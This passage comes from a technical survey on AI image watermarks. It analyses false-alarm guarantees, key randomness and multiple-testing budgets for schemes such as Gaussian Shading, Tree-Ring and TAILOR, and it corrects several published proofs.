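The result also covers random or maliciously chosen images if they are independent of the key. Even partial knowledge of the key breaks this condition. The earlier 100-bit detector requires 74 matches to keep the false alarm rate at one in a million. Someone who knows 40 of the key's bits and can make an image match them needs only 34 matches among the other 60, which happens by chance about 18% of the time.

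For a cosine detector, the hypercone formula is likewise exact for any nonzero feature vector if the key's direction is uniformly random. Gesny and colleagues conclude that the fixed-key and random-key p-values coincide for Stable Signature, TrustMark and VideoSeal, because the key and the features follow the same statistical model. But a key made from a bit string has entries of $\pm1/\sqrt M$, so it can point in only $2^M$ directions, and the formula is no longer exact for every image. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent terms, still gives a limit that does hold for every image:

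$$\Pr_U(\cos\ge c)\le e^{-Mc^2/2}.$$

With 256 features, the hypercone formula gives a threshold of 0.29 for one false alarm in a million, but this limit is about 20 in a million at that threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.33 brings the limit below one in a million. Gesny and colleagues also derive a random-key formula for Tree-Ring.

### Luminark

*Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the brightness of an image. The detector divides the image into $N$ square patches and computes each patch's luminance, a weighted average, between 0 and 1, of its red, green and blue values. The secret key assigns each patch a threshold $\tau_i$ and a sign $c_i$. A patch with sign $+1$ matches if its luminance is at least $\tau_i$, and a patch with sign $-1$ matches if its luminance is lower. The score $m$ is the fraction of patches that match. To mark an image, the software steers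 the generator towards the required pattern during generation. The detector computes $m$ directly from the finished image, without inversion.

Their Proposition 1 assumes that the signs are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and that the thresholds are independent draws from any distribution between 0 and 1. Then for every fixed image and every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$,

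$$\Pr\big(m\ge\tfrac12+\varepsilon\big)=\frac1{2^N}\sum_{k=\lceil N(1/2+\varepsilon)\rceil}^{N}\binom Nk\le e^{-N D(\varepsilon)},$$

where $D(\varepsilon)=(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)\ln(1+2\varepsilon)+(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)\ln(1-2\varepsilon)$.

The proposition is correct, but the published proof contains a minor error. Xu and colleagues set the probability that a threshold lies below the luminance $l$ equal to $l$, which is true only for uniformly distributed thresholds. The proof doesn't need this step. Each patch is either above or below its threshold, and a random sign agrees with that outcome half the time, whether or not the thresholds are random.

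For example, a 512×512 image divided into 32-pixel squares has 256 patches. A target of one false alarm in a million then requires at least 167 matches, or 65% of the patches, which has an exact probability of 0.62 in a million. Xu and colleagues set their threshold with the exact formula, not the looser exponential bound.

The proposition covers the random draw of the key, but the provider then keeps that key fixed, and real images have brightness patterns of their own. A pure white image exceeds every threshold, so its number of matches is the number of plus signs in the key. If the key has 167 or more, the detector flags every white image, and otherwise it flags none. Only about one random key in 1.6 million has that many, and a provider can rule this out by counting the plus signs. It is harder to rule out a chance resemblance between the key and, say, the usual layout of a landscape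 photograph. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiments with 20 different keys, but they used only 1,000 unmarked images per key, too few to reveal rates far below 1 in 1,000.

### Gaussian Shading

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gets its randomness from encryption. The method copies each bit of a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. It then encrypts these bits with ChaCha20, a stream cipher that expands a short secret into a long keystream of seemingly random bits. The cipher XORs the copied bits with the keystream, flipping a bit wherever the keystream has a 1. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise value, and the software draws the size at random. The result looks like ordinary Gaussian noise.

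To detect the mark, the software inverts the image and takes the signs of the estimated noise. It decrypts them with the same keystream, takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit, and counts how many of the 256 results match the message.

Inverting an unmarked photograph produces a string $a$ of 16,384 signs, which may be biased and correlated. But if the keystream $K$ is uniformly random, the decrypted string $a\oplus K$ is uniformly random too, because each possible result comes from exactly one keystream. Yang and colleagues use this argument to justify the binomial formula.

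ChaCha20 produces a pseudorandom keystream, so the argument also assumes that no feasible computation can tell this keystream from true coin flips. The detector's procedure of inverting an image, decrypting it and counting matches is a feasible computation. If some image had a noticeably different false alarm rate with ChaCha20 than with coin flips, running the detector on that image could be used to tell the two apart. The random-key guarantee therefore holds as long as the cipher is secure.

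The voting rule causes a separate problem, even with a perfect keystream. Yang and colleagues decode a bit as 1 only if more than half of its copies are 1. With 64 copies, a tie occurs 9.9% of the time and counts as 0, so each decoded bit on an unmarked image is 0 with probability 55%. This does no harm if the message has equal numbers of zeros and ones. For an all-zero message, the false alarm rate at 167 matches would be about 540 in a million, while the formula gives 0.62 in a million. Breaking ties at random would solve the problem. Choosing the message by coin flips would also solve it, because the random message would then take the place of the key in the proof above.

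Yang and colleagues also ran the detector on 50,000 unmarked photographs from ImageNet and found that the measured rates closely matched the formula. That is too few images to measure rates much below 1 in 50,000. If the experiment redrew the keystream for every image, the agreement already follows from the proof.

### The pseudorandom-code watermark

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) proves a bound on false alarms that does not depend on the security of a cipher. The watermark sets the signs of the starting noise using a pseudorandom code. The key contains a pad of 16,384 random bits and a long list of parity checks, each of which involves a few positions in the noise (three in most of the experiments). To mark an image, the software generates a fresh string of bits that satisfies the checks, flips a few of them at random, and XORs the result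 with the pad to hide it. To test an image, the detector inverts the generation process to estimate the starting noise, then removes the pad. A marked image then satisfies noticeably more than half of the checks, while an unmarked image satisfies about half.

The user chooses a maximum false alarm rate $F$ when generating the key. Theorem 2 then gives, for any fixed image $x$,

$$\Pr_{k}\big[\mathrm{Detect}_k(x)=\mathrm{True}\big]\le F,$$

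where the probability is over the random generation of the key $k$. The same bound applies to the decoder, which reads a message if there is one.

The proof again holds the image fixed. Inversion gives each position a number between $-1$ and $1$, which expresses how confident the detector is about the sign. For each check $w$, the detector multiplies the numbers at its positions to get $\hat s_w$. The pad contributes a further factor $a_w=\pm1$, and the score is

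$$\sum_w \log\frac{1+a_w\hat s_w}{2}.$$

The only random quantities in this sum are the $a_w$. Each is a fair coin flip because the pad is uniformly random. They are also independent, because the construction gives every check a position that no earlier check uses. Each term therefore lies above or below its own average, with equal probability, by $\tfrac12\big|\log\frac{1+\hat s_w}{1-\hat s_w}\big|$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such a sum can exceed its mean by a given amount. Gunn and colleagues set the threshold at

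$$\frac12\sum_w\log\frac{1-\hat s_w^2}{4}+\sqrt{C\log(1/F)},\qquad C=\frac12\sum_w\log^2\frac{1+\hat s_w}{1-\hat s_w}.$$

The first term is the mean of the score, and the second is the margin that makes the bound equal to $F$. The detector calculates a new threshold for each image, so it needs no sample of unmarked images.

The one exception is an image for which every $\hat s_w$ is exactly zero. The score then equals the threshold, and the published rule flags the image under every key. Real images are unlikely to produce this input, and requiring the score to be strictly greater than the threshold removes the exception.

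The decoder has a simpler guarantee, which comes from secret test bits in the key. A target false alarm rate of one in a million requires 20 test bits, which the software embeds along with the message. The decoder returns a message only if it recovers all the test bits. An image made without knowledge of the key passes with probability $2^{-20}$, or about 0.95 in a million.

Gunn and colleagues say that Theorem 2 holds unconditionally, since it makes no assumption about the noise estimated from an image. It does require that the image be independent of the key and that the pad's bits be truly random. If software generates the pad with a pseudorandom generator, the guarantee needs the same kind of assumption as the one for Gaussian Shading.

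Undetectability, the property in the paper's title, means that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones. Proving it requires a stronger assumption, that learning parity with noise is hard. This problem amounts to solving a large system of XOR equations when some of the answers are wrong. The parameters in the experiments also fall outside the range that the proof covers, and Gunn and colleagues advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical. Breaking undetectability would not change the false alarm rate for ordinary photographs, but it could help an attacker forge the mark.

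In their forgery experiments, Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize marked images, then altered unmarked images until the network classified them as marked. This pushed the false alarm rates of Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, a post-hoc watermark, well above their 1% target. The attack failed against the pseudorandom-code watermark because the network never learned to recognize the mark.

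### Detection as a test of independence

Information theory gives a more general form of these proofs. An unmarked image $X$ is independent of the key $U$, so the pair has the product distribution $P_X(x)P_U(u)$. Merhav and Sabbag used this distribution to define false alarms. Embedding makes the image depend on the key, so a detector tests whether the two are independent.

If the designer knows the joint distribution $P_{XU}$ for marked images, the most powerful test compares the two distributions through the ratio

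$$r(x,u)=\frac{P_{XU}(x,u)}{P_X(x)P_U(u)}=\frac{P(u\mid x)}{P_U(u)}.$$

For any image $x$, the average of the ratio $r=P(u\mid x)/P_U(u)$ over random keys is $\sum_u P_U(u)\,P(u\mid x)/P_U(u)=1$. A nonnegative quantity with average 1 can reach $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so a detector that flags an image when $r\ge1/\alpha$ has a random-key rate of at most $\alpha$ for every image. A wrong model of marked images makes the detector miss marked images, but the bound still holds because the calculation requires only that $P(u\mid x)$ sum to 1 over the keys.

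On marked images, the average of $\log_2 r$ is the mutual information between image and key. A false alarm rate of one in a million requires $\log_2 r$ to reach about 20 bits. With a uniformly random 16-bit key, $\log_2 r$ cannot exceed 16 bits, which explains the limit on short payloads noted earlier.

### When the detector keeps one key

An operator normally draws one key and uses it on every upload. One objection to a random-key guarantee is therefore that it averages over keys the operator never uses.

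Markov's inequality, the fact about averages used just above, gives a partial answer. Let $R(U)$ be the fixed-key rate of a randomly drawn key on some population of unmarked images. The average of $R(U)$ over keys is the random-key rate averaged over those images. If that average is at most $p$, then

$$\Pr_U\big(R(U)\ge a\big)\le\frac pa .$$

If $p$ is one in a million, at most 1% of keys can have a fixed-key rate of 1 in 10,000 or more. If more than 1% did, those keys alone would push the average above one in a million.

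A 1% chance of a rate a hundred times higher than advertised is not very reassuring, and for a fixed-key rate of one in a million the inequality gives no useful limit at all. The operator can get a stronger guarantee by setting a much lower random-key rate. For a 256-bit detector with fair matches:

| Target random-key rate | Matches required | Largest share of keys with a fixed-key rate of one in a million or more |
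|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 167 | no useful limit |
| 1 in a billion | 176 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 187 | 1 in 10 million |

A detector can require the extra matches and still miss few marked images. Yang and colleagues set Gaussian Shading for a false alarm rate of 1 in 10 trillion and still detected at least 99% of marked images in eight of nine test conditions. In the ninth, a strong change of brightness, they detected 95%. Nominal rates that seem needlessly low can therefore be useful, because they leave a margin for an unlucky choice of key.

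The inequality applies to one population at a time. A key with a low rate on uploads as a whole might still flag every copy of a particular company's logo. If the operator cares about a thousand populations, the chance that a random key is bad for at least one of them is at most a thousand times the bound for a single population, or 1 in 10,000 for the last row of the table. For a population of one image, the fixed-key rate is either 0 or 100%, so an image that triggers a false alarm will do so on every check with that key, however low the random-key rate is.

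Markov's inequality is often pessimistic, because it allows for the worst possible spread of rates across keys. The actual spread depends on how much unmarked images resemble one another after decoding. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent unmarked images and $p$ is the average rate, then

$$\operatorname{Var}R(U)=\Pr\big(U\text{ flags both }X\text{ and }X'\big)-p^2 .$$

When two decoded strings agree in about half their positions, a key that closely matches one is very unlikely to match the other. If most pairs of unmarked images decode to such strings, the false alarm rate for a fixed key stays close to the average over keys. But one key can flag many unmarked images at once if they all decode to nearly the same string. An operator can look for such clusters before choosing a key, and 10,000 unmarked images already give nearly 50 million pairs to compare.

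### Gaussian Shading with a fixed keystream

Of the in-generation watermarks they analyze, Gesny and colleagues consider only Gaussian Shading to have a sound p-value for a fixed key. They reason that its stream cipher makes the decrypted bits independent and uniform.

This is true when the keystream is random, but a fixed-key rate treats the keystream as a constant. Suppose that inversion gives a positive sign at some position for 60% of unmarked images. After XOR with a fixed bit, the result still takes one of its two values 60% of the time, and the keystream determines only which one. Dependence between images also survives decryption, because the keystream cancels:

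$$(a\oplus K)\oplus(a'\oplus K)=a\oplus a'.$$

Two blank pages that invert to the same signs decrypt to the same bits under every keystream, so the detector flags both or neither.

The cipher does make a bad fixed-key rate unlikely. Suppose every sign is positive 60% of the time, independently of the others. Without encryption, the majority vote among 64 copies would amplify this bias, and each decoded bit would be 1 about 93% of the time. A typical random keystream flips about half the copies, which cancels most of the bias. Leaving ties aside, each decoded bit then takes its more common value about 58% of the time, and which value is more common varies from bit to bit. Over 256 bits, the expected number of matches typically shifts by only 1.3, compared with a standard deviation of 8. At a threshold of 167 matches, this changes the false alarm rate by less than a factor of two.

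The p-value that Gesny and colleagues call sound is therefore a good approximation for most keystreams if unmarked images invert to sufficiently varied signs. Whether they do depends on the images and the inversion, so the cipher's security doesn't establish it.

Reusing a keystream changes how false alarms cluster, but not the random-key rate of any individual image or the expected number of false alarms. Suppose that ten million uploads are copies of the same blank page, and the random-key rate is one in a million. If the detector could draw a new keystream for every upload, it would flag about ten of them. With a single keystream, the average is still ten, but almost every keystream flags none of the copies, and one in a million flags all ten million.

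A real detector can't draw new keystreams freely, because it has to decrypt with the one that marked the image. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Gaussian Shading++* that the original scheme needs a unique keystream for each image, which makes keys hard to manage. The operator would have to store them all and try each one on every upload, and each try could raise a false alarm. Gunn and colleagues infer from the released code that the original paper's image-quality experiments used a new key for every image. In their own comparison they kept one key, as an operator would.

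Reuse also makes the key easier to learn. If the message and keystream stay the same, every marked image starts from noise with the same 16,384 signs. Gunn and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images, and it learned to recognize Gaussian Shading without the key. Gesny and colleagues averaged the differences between marked and unmarked images and obtained a distinct pattern. Ordinary photographs are still independent of the key, but the random-key guarantee doesn't cover images that somebody has altered using this pattern, because those images depend on the key.

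### New keystreams from one stored key

Gaussian Shading++ generates a new keystream for each image from a key that never changes. The software draws a random 32-bit seed, encodes it with a pseudorandom code, and places it in half of the starting noise. It combines the seed with a stored secret to produce the keystream that encrypts the message in the other half. The detector recovers the seed, recreates the keystream, and decrypts the message.

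For the false alarm rate, Yang and colleagues simply assume that the bits decoded from an unmarked image are independent and fair. The design supports a better argument. Even an unmarked photograph yields some seed when the decoder processes it. Suppose that the function that turns seeds into keystreams behaves like a truly random function, so that different seeds give independent keystreams. Let $w_\sigma$ be the share of unmarked images that decode to seed $\sigma$, and let $p$ be the false alarm rate for a random keystream. The fixed-key rate $R$ is then a weighted average of independent rates, one per seed, and

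$$\operatorname{Var}R\le p\sum_\sigma w_\sigma^2 .$$

If unmarked images were spread evenly over all $2^{32}$ seeds and $p$ were one in a million, the standard deviation of $R$ would be at most 0.015 in a million. Almost every stored key would then have a fixed-key rate within a few percent of the formula. If 10% of unmarked images decoded to the same seed, perhaps because the decoder returned a default value when it failed, they would all share one keystream. The bound on the standard deviation would rise to at least 100 in a million, and the operator would again depend on having drawn a lucky key. The distribution of seeds is easy to examine, unlike the false alarm rate itself, because a seed shared by 10% of photographs would show up in a sample of a few hundred.

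In a version for public verification, Yang and colleagues publish the detection keys, so anyone can construct an image that decrypts to chosen bits. Because the randomness of the key can't protect against that, the message includes a 224-bit digital signature, and the detector accepts an image only if the signature is valid. Protection then depends on how hard it is to forge a signature without the private signing key.

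A 32-bit seed is short for a large service. After about 77,000 images, there is an even chance that two have received the same seed and therefore the same keystream. Repeated seeds do not raise the false alarm rate for ordinary photographs, but they weaken the secrecy of the mark because anyone who inverts two images with the same keystream can cancel the keystream by XOR. *Reject and Report* (2026), a related design for undetectable watermarks, replaces the random seed with an index that the generator must never repeat under the same key. The generator derives a new pad from each index and encodes the index in the signs of the starting noise.

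## Theory: testing one image against many keys, crops or decoders

A false alarm guarantee for one test does not hold for a detector that runs many tests and reports the best result. Suppose a detector compares an unmarked image with 1,000 independent keys, and each comparison gives a valid p-value. The smallest of the 1,000 p-values will be 0.001 or less for 63% of unmarked images. Someone who treats that smallest value as an ordinary p-value will think the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.001 is 0.1%, when it is 63%.

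Detectors sometimes need to run many tests on one image. A company may give every user a different key, or a user may have cropped the image by an unknown amount. An image may also carry several watermarks, each with its own decoder.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose a detector runs $T$ tests on each image and flags the image if any of them reaches its threshold. Let $p_i$ be the false alarm rate of test $i$, and let $N$ be the number of tests that raise a false alarm on a random unmarked image. Since $N$ is a whole number, the chance that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its average:

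$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le \mathbb E[N]=\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i .$$

This is the union bound, which holds whether or not the tests are independent. Holding each test's false alarm rate to $\alpha/T$ is enough to keep the total rate at or below $\alpha$.

For independent tests, the exact rate is

$$\Pr(N\ge1)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{T}(1-p_i).$$

At low rates, the false alarm rate for independent tests is almost the same as the bound. When the total false alarm rate is set to one in a million, the two differ by less than one part in a million, so proving that the tests are independent would not let the designer lower the threshold noticeably. The bound is loose only when the same images trigger several tests. If all $T$ tests are copies of one test, the true rate is $p$ and the bound is $Tp$.

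The table applies the bound to the 100-bit detector from earlier, allowing a false alarm probability of one in a million per image. The second column assumes independent tests. The last two columns give the chance that one correctly aligned test finds the mark, assuming that editing leaves each bit of a marked image correct with the stated probability, independently of the others.

| Tests per image | False alarm rate if the threshold stays at 74 | Matches required | Marks found, 90% of bits correct | Marks found, 80% of bits correct |
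|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 in a million | 74 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 10 | 8.3 in a million | 76 | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.083% | 80 | 99.9% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 57% | 85 | 96% | 13% |

A million tests require only 11 more matches than one test. Hoeffding's inequality explains why the threshold rises so slowly. For $n$ bits, it guarantees the budget at a threshold of

$$\frac n2+\sqrt{\frac n2\ln\frac T\alpha},$$

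which grows with the square root of the logarithm of $T$. The extra matches cost little when the mark is nearly intact, but a lot when it is already close to the threshold.

The tests need not share the false alarm budget equally. A detector could require 74 matches on the image as received and 81 on each of 1,000 cropped or rotated versions. The first test contributes 0.83 in a million and the others contribute 0.14 in a million together, so the total stays below one in a million. An image that nobody has cropped or rotated is then as easy to detect as with a single test.

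### Fifty cones

Gesny and Giboulot's version of Broken Arrows uses 50 secret hypercones in 128 dimensions. The detector flags an image if its feature vector falls inside any cone, so they bound the false alarm rate by 50 times the rate for one cone.

With isotropic features, a single double cone has a false alarm rate of one in a million at a cosine threshold of 0.415. To keep the total at one in a million with 50 cones, each cone can have a rate of only one in 50 million, which raises the threshold to 0.469 and shrinks each cone's half-angle from about 65 to 62 degrees.

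At a fixed threshold, using several cones raises the false alarm rate almost exactly fiftyfold if their axes are perpendicular, as in the original design, although Gesny and Giboulot describe the rate as only slightly higher. The squared cosines of the angles between a vector and perpendicular axes cannot add up to more than 1, so a vector close to one axis is less likely to be close to another. Vectors therefore fall in more than one cone extremely rarely, and the union bound is nearly exact.

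Furon and colleagues warn that such bounds are usually tight only over a small range of parameters. Here, that range includes the thresholds that matter. At much lower thresholds, the cones would overlap heavily and the bound could exceed 1.

### Tracing an image to one of many users

Fernandez and colleagues also use Stable Signature to trace images. Each user receives a copy of the generator with its own random 48-bit string. The tracing software compares the string decoded from an image with all $N$ users' strings and names the user with the most matches, provided that the count reaches the threshold. If $p$ is the rate for one string, they give the overall false alarm rate as

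$$1-(1-p)^N\approx Np .$$

The derivation of this formula assumes that the bits decoded from unmarked images are independent and fair. The random-key rate again does not need that assumption. The users' strings come from separate coin flips, so the $N$ tests are independent even though they all use the same decoded bits.

To keep the false alarm rate below one in a million, the threshold must rise from 41 matches with one user to 44 with 1,000 users. The same calculation gives 46 matches for 100,000 users and 47 for a million, which allows only one wrong bit. If an operator kept the threshold at 44 while growing from 1,000 to 100,000 users, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.76 to 76 in a million.

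Fernandez and colleagues measured how much the stricter threshold reduces detection. They generated 100 images with each of 1,000 models and added the strings of users who had made no images. Among 100,000 users, they identified the right one for 98% of unedited images. The figure fell to 40% after a combination of cropping, brightening and JPEG compression. A detector with a single key detected 65% of images with these combined edits at a false alarm rate of one in a billion, which corresponds to the threshold for 1,000 users.

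Tracing can also attribute a marked image to the wrong user. Fernandez and colleagues saw no such case, because a threshold high enough to exclude unmarked images also makes a marked image unlikely to match another user's string. This relies on the strings being random. If users received consecutive serial numbers, two strings could differ in one bit, and a single decoding error could identify the wrong user.

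Longer strings make tracing much easier. With the 256 bits of Gaussian Shading, having a million users raises the required number of matching bits from 167 (65%) to 184 (72%). Yang and colleagues tested this case with 1,000 users who made ten images each, while the remaining users held keys but made no images. Tracing was almost perfect in seven of nine editing conditions, and it succeeded for 95% of images after a strong change of brightness. The many-user formula agreed closely with the false alarms they counted in their ImageNet test.

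The formula also covers an operator who stores a separate keystream for every image. With ten billion keystreams, keeping the false alarm rate across all of them to one in a million per image requires at least 193 matches out of 256, which an intact mark easily reaches. Computing time is the harder problem, because the detector has to decrypt the estimated noise ten billion times for each upload.

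### Searching over crops, scales and rotations

Cropping or rotating a marked image may leave the pattern intact but move it to where the decoder does not expect it. The detector can undo the change by trying many crops and angles, and each attempt is another test.

The steps between attempted crop sizes may have to be very small. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Made to Measure* for VINE, a post-hoc watermark designed to survive AI editing. Their detector tries 133 centred crops, with sides from 34% to 100% of the image in steps of half a percentage point. At the right size, the decoder recovered at least 99.9% of the bits on average. One step away, the average was between 36% and 81%, and two steps away it was at most 51%, about what guessing would give.

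Such searches grow quickly when they combine several kinds of change. Trying 360 angles, 50 scales and 50 shifts in each of two directions takes 45 million tests. With 100 bits, the union bound requires 87 of them to match, which is still practical for a well-preserved mark. But even at a millisecond per test, the search would take more than 12 hours per image.

Merhav, in *An Information–Theoretic View of Watermark Embedding–Detection and Geometric Attacks*, proves that exhaustive search over possible distortions is asymptotically optimal. The union bound suggests why, since the false alarm rate of one test can fall exponentially as the number of features grows. If the number of possible distortions grows more slowly than exponentially, dividing the false alarm budget among them hardly affects the exponential rate. The result applies in the limit of very long feature vectors, so it gives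 little indication of the penalty with 100 bits.

Neighbouring crops of an unmarked image may decode to similar strings, so the union bound may count the same false alarm several times. Correcting for this would lower the threshold only slightly. Even if 1,000 crops behaved like 100 independent tests, the threshold would fall from 80 to 78.

A wrong single-test rate is a more serious problem. Lichtenauer, Setyawan and colleagues (2003), in *Exhaustive geometrical search and the false positive watermark detection probability*, found that the chance of a false alarm in a geometric search varied with the image and the key. Averaged over both, it was higher than a model of independent, identical tests predicted. When false alarms are rare, correlation between the tests can't explain a large excess, because the prediction for independent tests is already close to the union bound. In that case,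 the individual tests must have raised false alarms more often than the model assumed.

Searching can make such errors worse, because it pushes the threshold further into the tail. The decoder discussed earlier gives each bit its more common value 60% of the time. With a key that contains that value in every position, its false alarm rate at 74 matches is nearly 3,000 times the binomial value. At 80 matches, the threshold for 1,000 tests, the rate is about 16 in a million, nearly 30,000 times the binomial value. Over 1,000 tests, the total false alarm rate could reach 1.6% instead of the intended one in a million.

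### TAILOR: several watermarks under one budget

Li and colleagues' system, TAILOR, combines up to three post-hoc watermarks: VINE, TrustMark and VideoSeal. VINE resists attempts to remove the mark by regenerating the image with a diffusion model, but it fails when the image is cropped or rotated. TrustMark survives moderate cropping but is weaker against regeneration. The user specifies which edits the mark must survive and the acceptable false alarm rate, image quality and processing time. TAILOR then selects a combination of watermarks, their strengths and, if necessary, one type of geometric search.

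All the watermarks in a combination carry the same 100-bit string. The detector tests each decoder's output separately and, if there are several decoders, also tests the sum of their outputs. If none of these tests succeeds, it starts the geometric search and stops at the first match. TAILOR divides the budget equally among all the tests that the detector is allowed to run, including those that it skips when it stops early. For a budget of one in a million, this gives:

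| Combination | Tests allowed | Matches required |
|---|---|---|
| One watermark, no search | 1 | 74 |
| Three watermarks, no search | 4 | 76 |
| TrustMark with 81 shifted windows | 82 | 78 |
| VINE and VideoSeal with 133 crops for VINE | 136 | 79 |
| Three watermarks with up to 65 rotations each | 199 | 79 |

The extra tests are worth running. Averaged over five kinds of use, TAILOR met 96% of requests, compared with 73% when limited to one watermark.

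The allowed false alarm rate covers checking an image against one identity. A service that checked a million identities with the 136-test detector would have to divide that rate by 136 million, which would raise the required number of matches from 79 to 87.

Li and colleagues justify the binomial formula for each test by using a secret key to generate a permutation and a mask of 100 random signs for every combination of watermark and identity. Before embedding the string, the software shuffles its bits and flips those where the mask is negative. The detector reverses both steps. On an unmarked image, the random signs serve as the random key in the single-test proof, so the number of matches follows the binomial distribution even if the decoder's outputs are biased or correlated. The detector counts an output of exactly zero as a mismatch, which can lower the false alarm rate but not raise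 it.

The same argument works for the summed outputs. Let $y_{f,j}$ be the number that decoder $f$ returns for bit $j$ and $m_{f,j}$ its random sign. The detector uses

$$\sum_f m_{f,j}\,y_{f,j}.$$

Reversing all the signs for bit $j$ reverses the sign of the sum, so positive and negative sums are equally likely. Different bits use different signs, so their matches are independent. The summed test depends on the separate tests, and the rotated views all reuse the same masks, but the union bound holds despite this dependence. The bound uses the permutation only to keep each bit in a separate position.

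### Choosing the detector after looking at data

TAILOR tries up to 16 combinations on the user's own images before choosing one. Choosing a test after seeing results often invalidates its p-value, so it might seem the budget should also cover the rejected combinations.

Li and colleagues prove that it need not. Their Proposition 1 bounds the false alarm rate by $\alpha$ however many combinations the software tried and however it chose among them. Only the tests in the final detector count, because the rejected combinations never get a chance to flag an image in use. The result requires four assumptions:

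- The signs in the masks are independent and fair, including those for different identities.
- The identity in use is new. Calibration used other identities, so its results reveal nothing about the new masks.
- The unmarked image is independent of the new masks. This excludes images derived from ones marked with that identity, and images that somebody has adjusted using the detector's answers.
- The decoders' raw outputs and the list of crops or rotations to try do not depend on the new masks.

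The proof fixes the unmarked image and everything that happened during calibration, so the choice of detector, its threshold and the raw outputs are constants, while the new masks are still random. Each test has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha/T$, so by the union bound the whole detector has a rate of at most $\alpha$. In practice the software generates the masks with HMAC-SHA512, a standard keyed function, so the guarantee also depends on the security of that function, just as the guarantee for Gaussian Shading depends on the security of its cipher.

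The requirement for a new identity prevents a form of overfitting. If TAILOR calibrated with the identity it was going to use, it would favour combinations that reliably recover that identity's string, possibly because the decoders already tend to output that string on unmarked images. This bias would improve detection during calibration but raise the false alarm rate afterwards.

The fourth assumption rules out a search that adjusts the angle step by step to increase the number of matches, because the match counts would determine which views the detector tries next. A designer could still use such a search by counting every view it might reach, but that number could be enormous.

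Li and colleagues tested their chosen combinations with new identities. Of 7,130 requests that succeeded on a new set of images with the calibration identities, 7,120 also succeeded with new identities. These results measure detection. For false alarms, they report the theoretical bound instead of a measured rate. The bound applies to the random-key rate, so it does not guarantee a low fixed-key rate for an identity once its masks are set.

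## Experiments on Tree-Ring and RoBIN, which threshold a distance

Tree-Ring's p-values rely on the assumption that inverting any unmarked image produces independent Gaussian noise, not on the randomness of the key. Gesny and colleagues tested this assumption on photographs and found that the p-values were far too low. RoBIN, which inserts a similar pattern later in the generation, departs even further from the assumption. Researchers still use both schemes, and Pan, Guan and colleagues (2026) include them in MarkDiffusion, a toolkit for watermarking diffusion models.

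### The ring pattern

Stable Diffusion starts from four 64×64 grids of Gaussian noise. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that alters one of these grids before generating the image. The software computes the grid's Fourier transform, which describes the grid as a sum of waves, with a complex number giving each wave's strength and position. These numbers form another 64×64 grid, with the slowest waves in the middle. The software divides a disc around the middle into rings and replaces all the numbers on each ring with a single secret value, drawn for that ring from a Gaussian distribution. It then transforms the grid back and generates the image as usual. The original experiments used a disc of radius 10, which covers 317 frequencies.

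The rings are meant to survive rotation. Rotating an image also rotates its Fourier transform, but a ring with a constant value stays the same.

Detection begins by inverting the generation process. The DDIM sampler, a common way of running diffusion models, adds no fresh randomness during generation, so its steps are nearly reversible. Undoing a step exactly would require the network's noise prediction for the noisier grid, which is not yet known, so the software uses the prediction for the current grid instead. The prompt is also unavailable, so the software runs the model with an empty one.

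The detector then takes the Fourier transform of the recovered noise and measures its average distance from the key over the disc $\mathcal M$:

$$d=\frac1{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}|y_i-k_i| .$$

Here $y_i$ is the recovered value at frequency $i$, $k_i$ is the key's value there, and $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of frequencies in the disc.

### From a distance to a p-value

For the p-value, Wen and colleagues use squared distances. Their null hypothesis is that the recovered values $y_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and a common variance $\sigma^2$. The detector estimates the variance separately for each image, as the average of $|y_i|^2$ over the disc, and computes

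$$\eta=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}|y_i-k_i|^2 .$$

If one adds up the squares of $m$ independent Gaussian variables, each with variance one, the sum follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. "Noncentral" means that the variables can have nonzero means, and the noncentrality parameter is the sum of the squared means. Subtracting the key from $y_i$ gives it a mean of $-k_i$. Wen and colleagues therefore set

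$$p=\Pr\big(\chi^2_{|\mathcal M|}(\lambda)\le\eta\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in\mathcal M}|k_i|^2 .$$

For example, with the disc of 317 frequencies and a key that has the same average power as the noise, $\lambda$ is also 317. The formula gives unmarked images an average score of 634 with a standard deviation of 44. A score of about 446 has a p-value of one in a million.

Wen and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with a single histogram. The formula requires individual values to follow a bell curve and to be independent, and a histogram can show only the first.

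Later papers adopted the formula without testing it further. *SuperMark* (2024), which proposes another diffusion-based watermark, repeats it unchanged. *METR* (2024), which extends Tree-Ring to carry messages, describes large p-values as a sign of the watermark, whereas under the formula above small p-values indicate one. Anyone comparing p-values from the two papers needs to check which convention each uses.

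### True Gaussian noise

Gesny and colleagues first ran the detector's original code on the easiest possible input, noise drawn directly from a Gaussian distribution. Even then, the histogram of p-values was not flat.

The reason is a symmetry of the Fourier transform. The starting noise consists of real numbers, so its Fourier values at opposite frequencies must be complex conjugates, $a+bi$ and $a-bi$. A Tree-Ring key breaks this rule by assigning the same complex value to every point on a ring. Transforming the pattern back gives a grid with imaginary parts, which the software discards because the network accepts only real numbers. A ring meant to have the value $a+bi$ ends up with $a$, but the detector still compares it with $a+bi$. *Semantic Watermarking Reinvented* (Lee and Cho, 2025) independently describes the same flaw and shows that the imaginary part of the pattern is almost entirely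 lost.

Gesny and colleagues fixed the detector by giving the key the required symmetry and summing over only half of the disc. The p-values were then uniform on true Gaussian noise.

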